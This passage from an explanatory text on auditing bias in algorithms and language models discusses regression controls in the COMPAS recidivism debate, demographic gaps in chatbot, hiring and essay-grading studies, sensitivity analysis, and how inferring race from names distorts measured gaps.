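Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, replied that even the adjusted gap might not be an effect of race. They estimated that COMPAS scores fall steeply with age among young adults and more gradually later, and they criticised ProPublica for assuming a straight line. The published regression uses three age bands rather than a straight line, but it treats everyone between 25 and 45 alike, while Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw score falls by 0.82 points between those ages. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average than the white defendants, the race coefficient would include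 some of the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues also note that COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items, many of which are missing from the public data, including all 22 on education, work and substance abuse. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. Only the software's maker could check the assumptions behind their reconstruction, so it casts doubt on the race coefficient but does not show that the true value is zero.

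### Which differences to hold fixed

Auditors should control for a *common cause*, something that affects both the group and the outcome. Suppose an auditor combines chat logs from a legal-advice site, where most users belong to group A, with logs from a recipe site, where most belong to group B. The site affects both who is in the sample and what they ask. Without a control for site, the group's coefficient would include the site's effect.

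Controlling for something that group membership influences can hide a disparity. Perhaps group A asks more legal questions because landlords discriminate against its members. The adjusted odds ratio of 1 still correctly shows that the chatbot treats identical questions alike. But group A's members get refusals nearly three times as often, and a company that published only the adjusted figure would conceal this.

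The same doubt applies to prior offences in the COMPAS regression. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a defendant's record already reflects race, and holding it fixed removes that part of the disparity. The control for reoffending has the same weakness, because ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests. It is also an unusual control, because the reoffending happened after the scoring and could not have influenced the score. ProPublica included it to allow for a difference in actual reoffending between the groups.

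An auditor can't use a statistical test to choose between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, because they measure different things. The auditor should usually report both and explain why each control is in the regression.

### Real conversations before an identical question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own demographics. They placed each conversation before the same questions, such as what starting salary to ask for, and recorded how two open language models answered. Their mixed models used a logit link for yes-or-no answers, with White people and men as reference categories. In some subject areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. The differences could be small,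 and the largest average salary gap was just over $400.

Nearly all the Black participants were from Africa, and nearly all the participants from Africa were Black, so Kearney and colleagues did not try to separate ethnicity from region. Their coefficient for Black users mainly compares people from Africa with White people from elsewhere, which makes it weak evidence about Black Americans. The race coefficients may also reflect differences in conversation topic, because they controlled for whether the researchers had asked for a conversation about values or controversy, but not for its topic.

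Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added conversation topic to the analysis. They used the same conversations and 26,521 more from the United States and India, and tested three open models, the newest of which was Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. They averaged the results for each participant before comparing groups, so that a person with many conversations did not count as several independent cases.

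The gaps between groups were again small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was $360 on average and $571 at most. For yes-or-no questions, the largest significant gap was 4.9 percentage points. By contrast, individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the participants' demographics, the conversation's topic, and features such as emotion, politeness and readability as predictors in regressions. Topic was generally the strongest. A conversation about luxury travel raised the salary a model recommended, while one about a tight budget or a job search lowered it. Younger participants talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations.

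Adding topic to the regressions shrank the demographic coefficients by only about 14%, averaged across models, datasets and subject areas. Topic explains much of the variation between individual conversations, but on this evidence it explains a small part of the gaps between groups. The 14% may be too low for people who choose their own topics. In the larger dataset, most participants received a ready-made opening prompt, so their topics could hardly reflect their backgrounds. In the other, the 22 topic categories covered only 70% of conversations. The regressions also penalised large coefficients, which can shift weight between related variables and makes the 14% reduction harder to interpret.

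The models probably did not infer the users' demographics and respond to them. When the researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes from the conversations, it did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. But a user who receives worse advice because of an earlier topic is still worse off, even if the model inferred nothing about them.

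### Applications and essays

Removing names does not make groups of real applicants comparable. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had several models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and contact details deleted. With GPT-4o, 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates reached the median score, a selection ratio of 0.77. Names cannot have caused this gap, but differences in qualifications, wording or the jobs people applied for could have, and the comparison had no controls to separate them. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model produced the most even results by race.

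One way to control for essay quality is to compare the model's score with a human's. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o grade American school essays that trained raters had already scored. The outcome in their regression was the model's error relative to the human score, which adjusts for quality to the extent that the raters judged fairly.

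In separate requests, GPT-4o guessed whether each writer was a native English speaker. For some essay topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them correctly. Recognising a non-native speaker might change the grade, but the researchers did not assign recognition, and essays with the clearest signs of a second language may be both easier to recognise and harder to score. Five of the six topics also had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each.

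### How strong an unmeasured factor would have to be

Real data never include every relevant difference. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how much of a gap an unmeasured factor could explain. For a factor with the same effect in both groups, the calculation in percentage points is

part of the gap explained = effect of the factor on the outcome × difference in how common it is

In the chatbot example, legal questions raise the refusal rate by 18 percentage points, and their share of questions is 40 points higher in group A. Together these differences account for 0.40 × 18 = 7.2 points, which is the whole gap between the two groups' refusal rates of 11% and 3.8%. A factor that raised refusals by 10 points and was 20 points more common in group A could explain only 2 of those 7.2 points.

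A similar limit exists for ratios of probabilities. Suppose a factor is g times as common in one group as in the other and makes the outcome up to h times as likely. It can then inflate the ratio between the groups by at most

B = g × h / (g + h − 1)

For the COMPAS reference profile, the ratio between Black and White defendants was 1.45. If g and h are both 1.5, B is 1.125 and the remaining ratio is at least 1.45/1.125 = 1.29. If both are 2, the remaining ratio is at least 1.09. If both are about 2.3, the factor could explain the entire gap.

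The effect of age helps to judge whether such values are realistic. Being under 25 made a higher score 2.5 times as likely for the reference profile. To account for the race coefficient, an unmeasured factor with an effect that strong would need to be about twice as common among Black defendants as among White defendants with the same age band, record and other controls. The missing answers about work and substance abuse might differ that much between the two groups, so the race coefficient is less certain than its distance of seven standard errors from zero suggests.

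### When the auditor has to guess the groups

Many logs contain names but no demographics, so auditors infer each person's group. Wrong guesses usually shrink the gap. Take two groups of equal size with approval rates of 50% and 40%, and suppose the auditor puts 20% of each group in the other. The apparent rates are

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

If 20% of each group is mislabelled and the groups are the same size, a true 10-point gap between Black and White people appears as 6 points. The gap shrinks further when the groups are unequal in size. With 13 Black people for every 60 White people and the same error rates, only 46% of those labelled Black are Black, and a 10-point gap appears as 4.1 points. Both calculations assume that, within each group, the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

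Inferring race from names with a strict cut-off can undercount Black people. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, inferred race for 1.6 million scientific authors in the United States. A common rule is to label people only if at least 90% of those with their name belong to one group. This rule leaves out everyone with the surname Lee, because 44% of people with that name are Asian, 37% are White and 17% are Black. Black and White Americans share many names, so few Black authors meet the cut-off. Every method the researchers tested at 90% severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted White authors. The researchers measured these errors against an estimate that was also based on surnames, because the authors' actual race was unknown.

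Kozlowski and colleagues recommend counting each person fractionally, so that someone named Lee counts as 0.44 of an Asian person, 0.37 of a White person and so on. This works well for estimating a group's share of a population but poorly for estimating gaps between groups. If the auditor in the example knew only that each guess was 80% certain, the fractional averages would be 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 42% = 46.8% and 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 48% = 43.2%, shrinking the gap further, from 6 points to 3.6.

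A test on real voters gave the same result. For *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel sampled 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. Black voters were 52.9 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. When each voter got a single label, every tool understated this gap, by 36% to 65%. Fractional weights understated it by 58% to 81%, even though the weights from one tool estimated the Black share of the sample to within 0.3 percentage points.

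### Names that a model declines to classify

Three of the tools were language models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled only half of the voters and was correct for 89.3% of those, more than any other tool. Its apparent lead over pyethnicity, a specialised classifier, came from leaving out harder names. When the researchers kept only the half of the voters pyethnicity was most confident about, it was correct for 94.1%.

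The omissions also biased comparisons between groups. Haiku labelled 82% of Hispanic voters, 33% of White voters and 25% of Black voters, and the Black voters it called "Unknown" were older than average. In the full sample, White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters. According to Haiku's labels, they were 10.3 years older. Pipal and colleagues split this error of 6.0 years exactly:

total error = error from wrong labels + error from missing labels

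Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years, so the age gap would have been far too large even if every label had been correct. Reweighting the labelled voters by race cannot fix this, because the omissions depended on age within each race. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's guesses made the age gap almost right, but it increased the understatement of the registration gap from 19 to 26 percentage points because the extra labels introduced more mistakes.

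BIRDiE estimated the registration gap most accurately, at 54.1 points against a true gap of 52.9. It models race and the outcome together instead of first labelling each person's race. It assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to the name. This is plausible for party registration, but it fails if the name itself affects a language model's output, which many audits are designed to detect. An auditor of such a system should ask a random sample of users or applicants for their race and gender, then use the answers to measure how often the guesses are wrong or missing in each group and whether those errors are related to the outcome.
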